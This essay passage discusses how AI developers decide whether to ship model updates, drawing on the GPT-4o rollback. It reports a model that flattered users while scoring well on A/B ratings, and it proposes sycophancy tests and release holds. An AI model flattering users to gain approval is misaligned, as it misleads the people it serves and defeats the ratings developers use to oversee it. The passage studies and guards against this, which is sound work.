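Expert testers' doubts will usually be wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 and about 19 of the 95 sound ones. Only 4 of their 23 doubts, or 17%, will be justified. A manager who has seen several false alarms might reasonably start to ignore the testers' doubts.

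The A/B test can't settle whether the model is faulty, because a good result is reassuring only if users would dislike the fault. If the suspected fault is flattery, users like the faulty version at least as much as a sound one, and the chance of a fault is still at least 17% after a good result. In the GPT-4o case, the favorable A/B results gave almost no information about what the testers had noticed.

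The doubt should therefore lead to a test. The testers pick out the replies that bothered them, someone describes what those replies have in common, and the team measures how often that problem occurs in the old and new versions. In the example, the developer would delay 23 updates out of 100 and catch 4 of the 5 faulty ones. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so at that rate it would have investigated roughly one doubt a year. A delay of a few days seems minor compared with an emergency rollback.

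After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating behavior problems, such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It says it will do this based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, consider an early test phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

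### Who can stop a release

These commitments cover what can stop a launch but not who can stop it. Who decides matters because the people who see the favorable numbers are often the ones who want to ship. A developer could let one person outside the product team delay a release over an unexplained doubt, without proving that a fault exists. Anyone who overrules that person would have to give their reasons in writing before the launch, so the company can later check who was usually right. Each hold should expire after a set time, such as a week, unless testing finds a problem. Otherwise one cautious person could block every update, and users would lose the improvements.

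The same person needs the power to withdraw a version. OpenAI took two days to recognize the problem and about another day to restore the old model, which was possible only because it still had that model ready to run. Releasing to a small share of users first would limit the harm, but only if somebody reads their conversations, because a flattering model will look like a success at every stage of a slow rollout if the developer only counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
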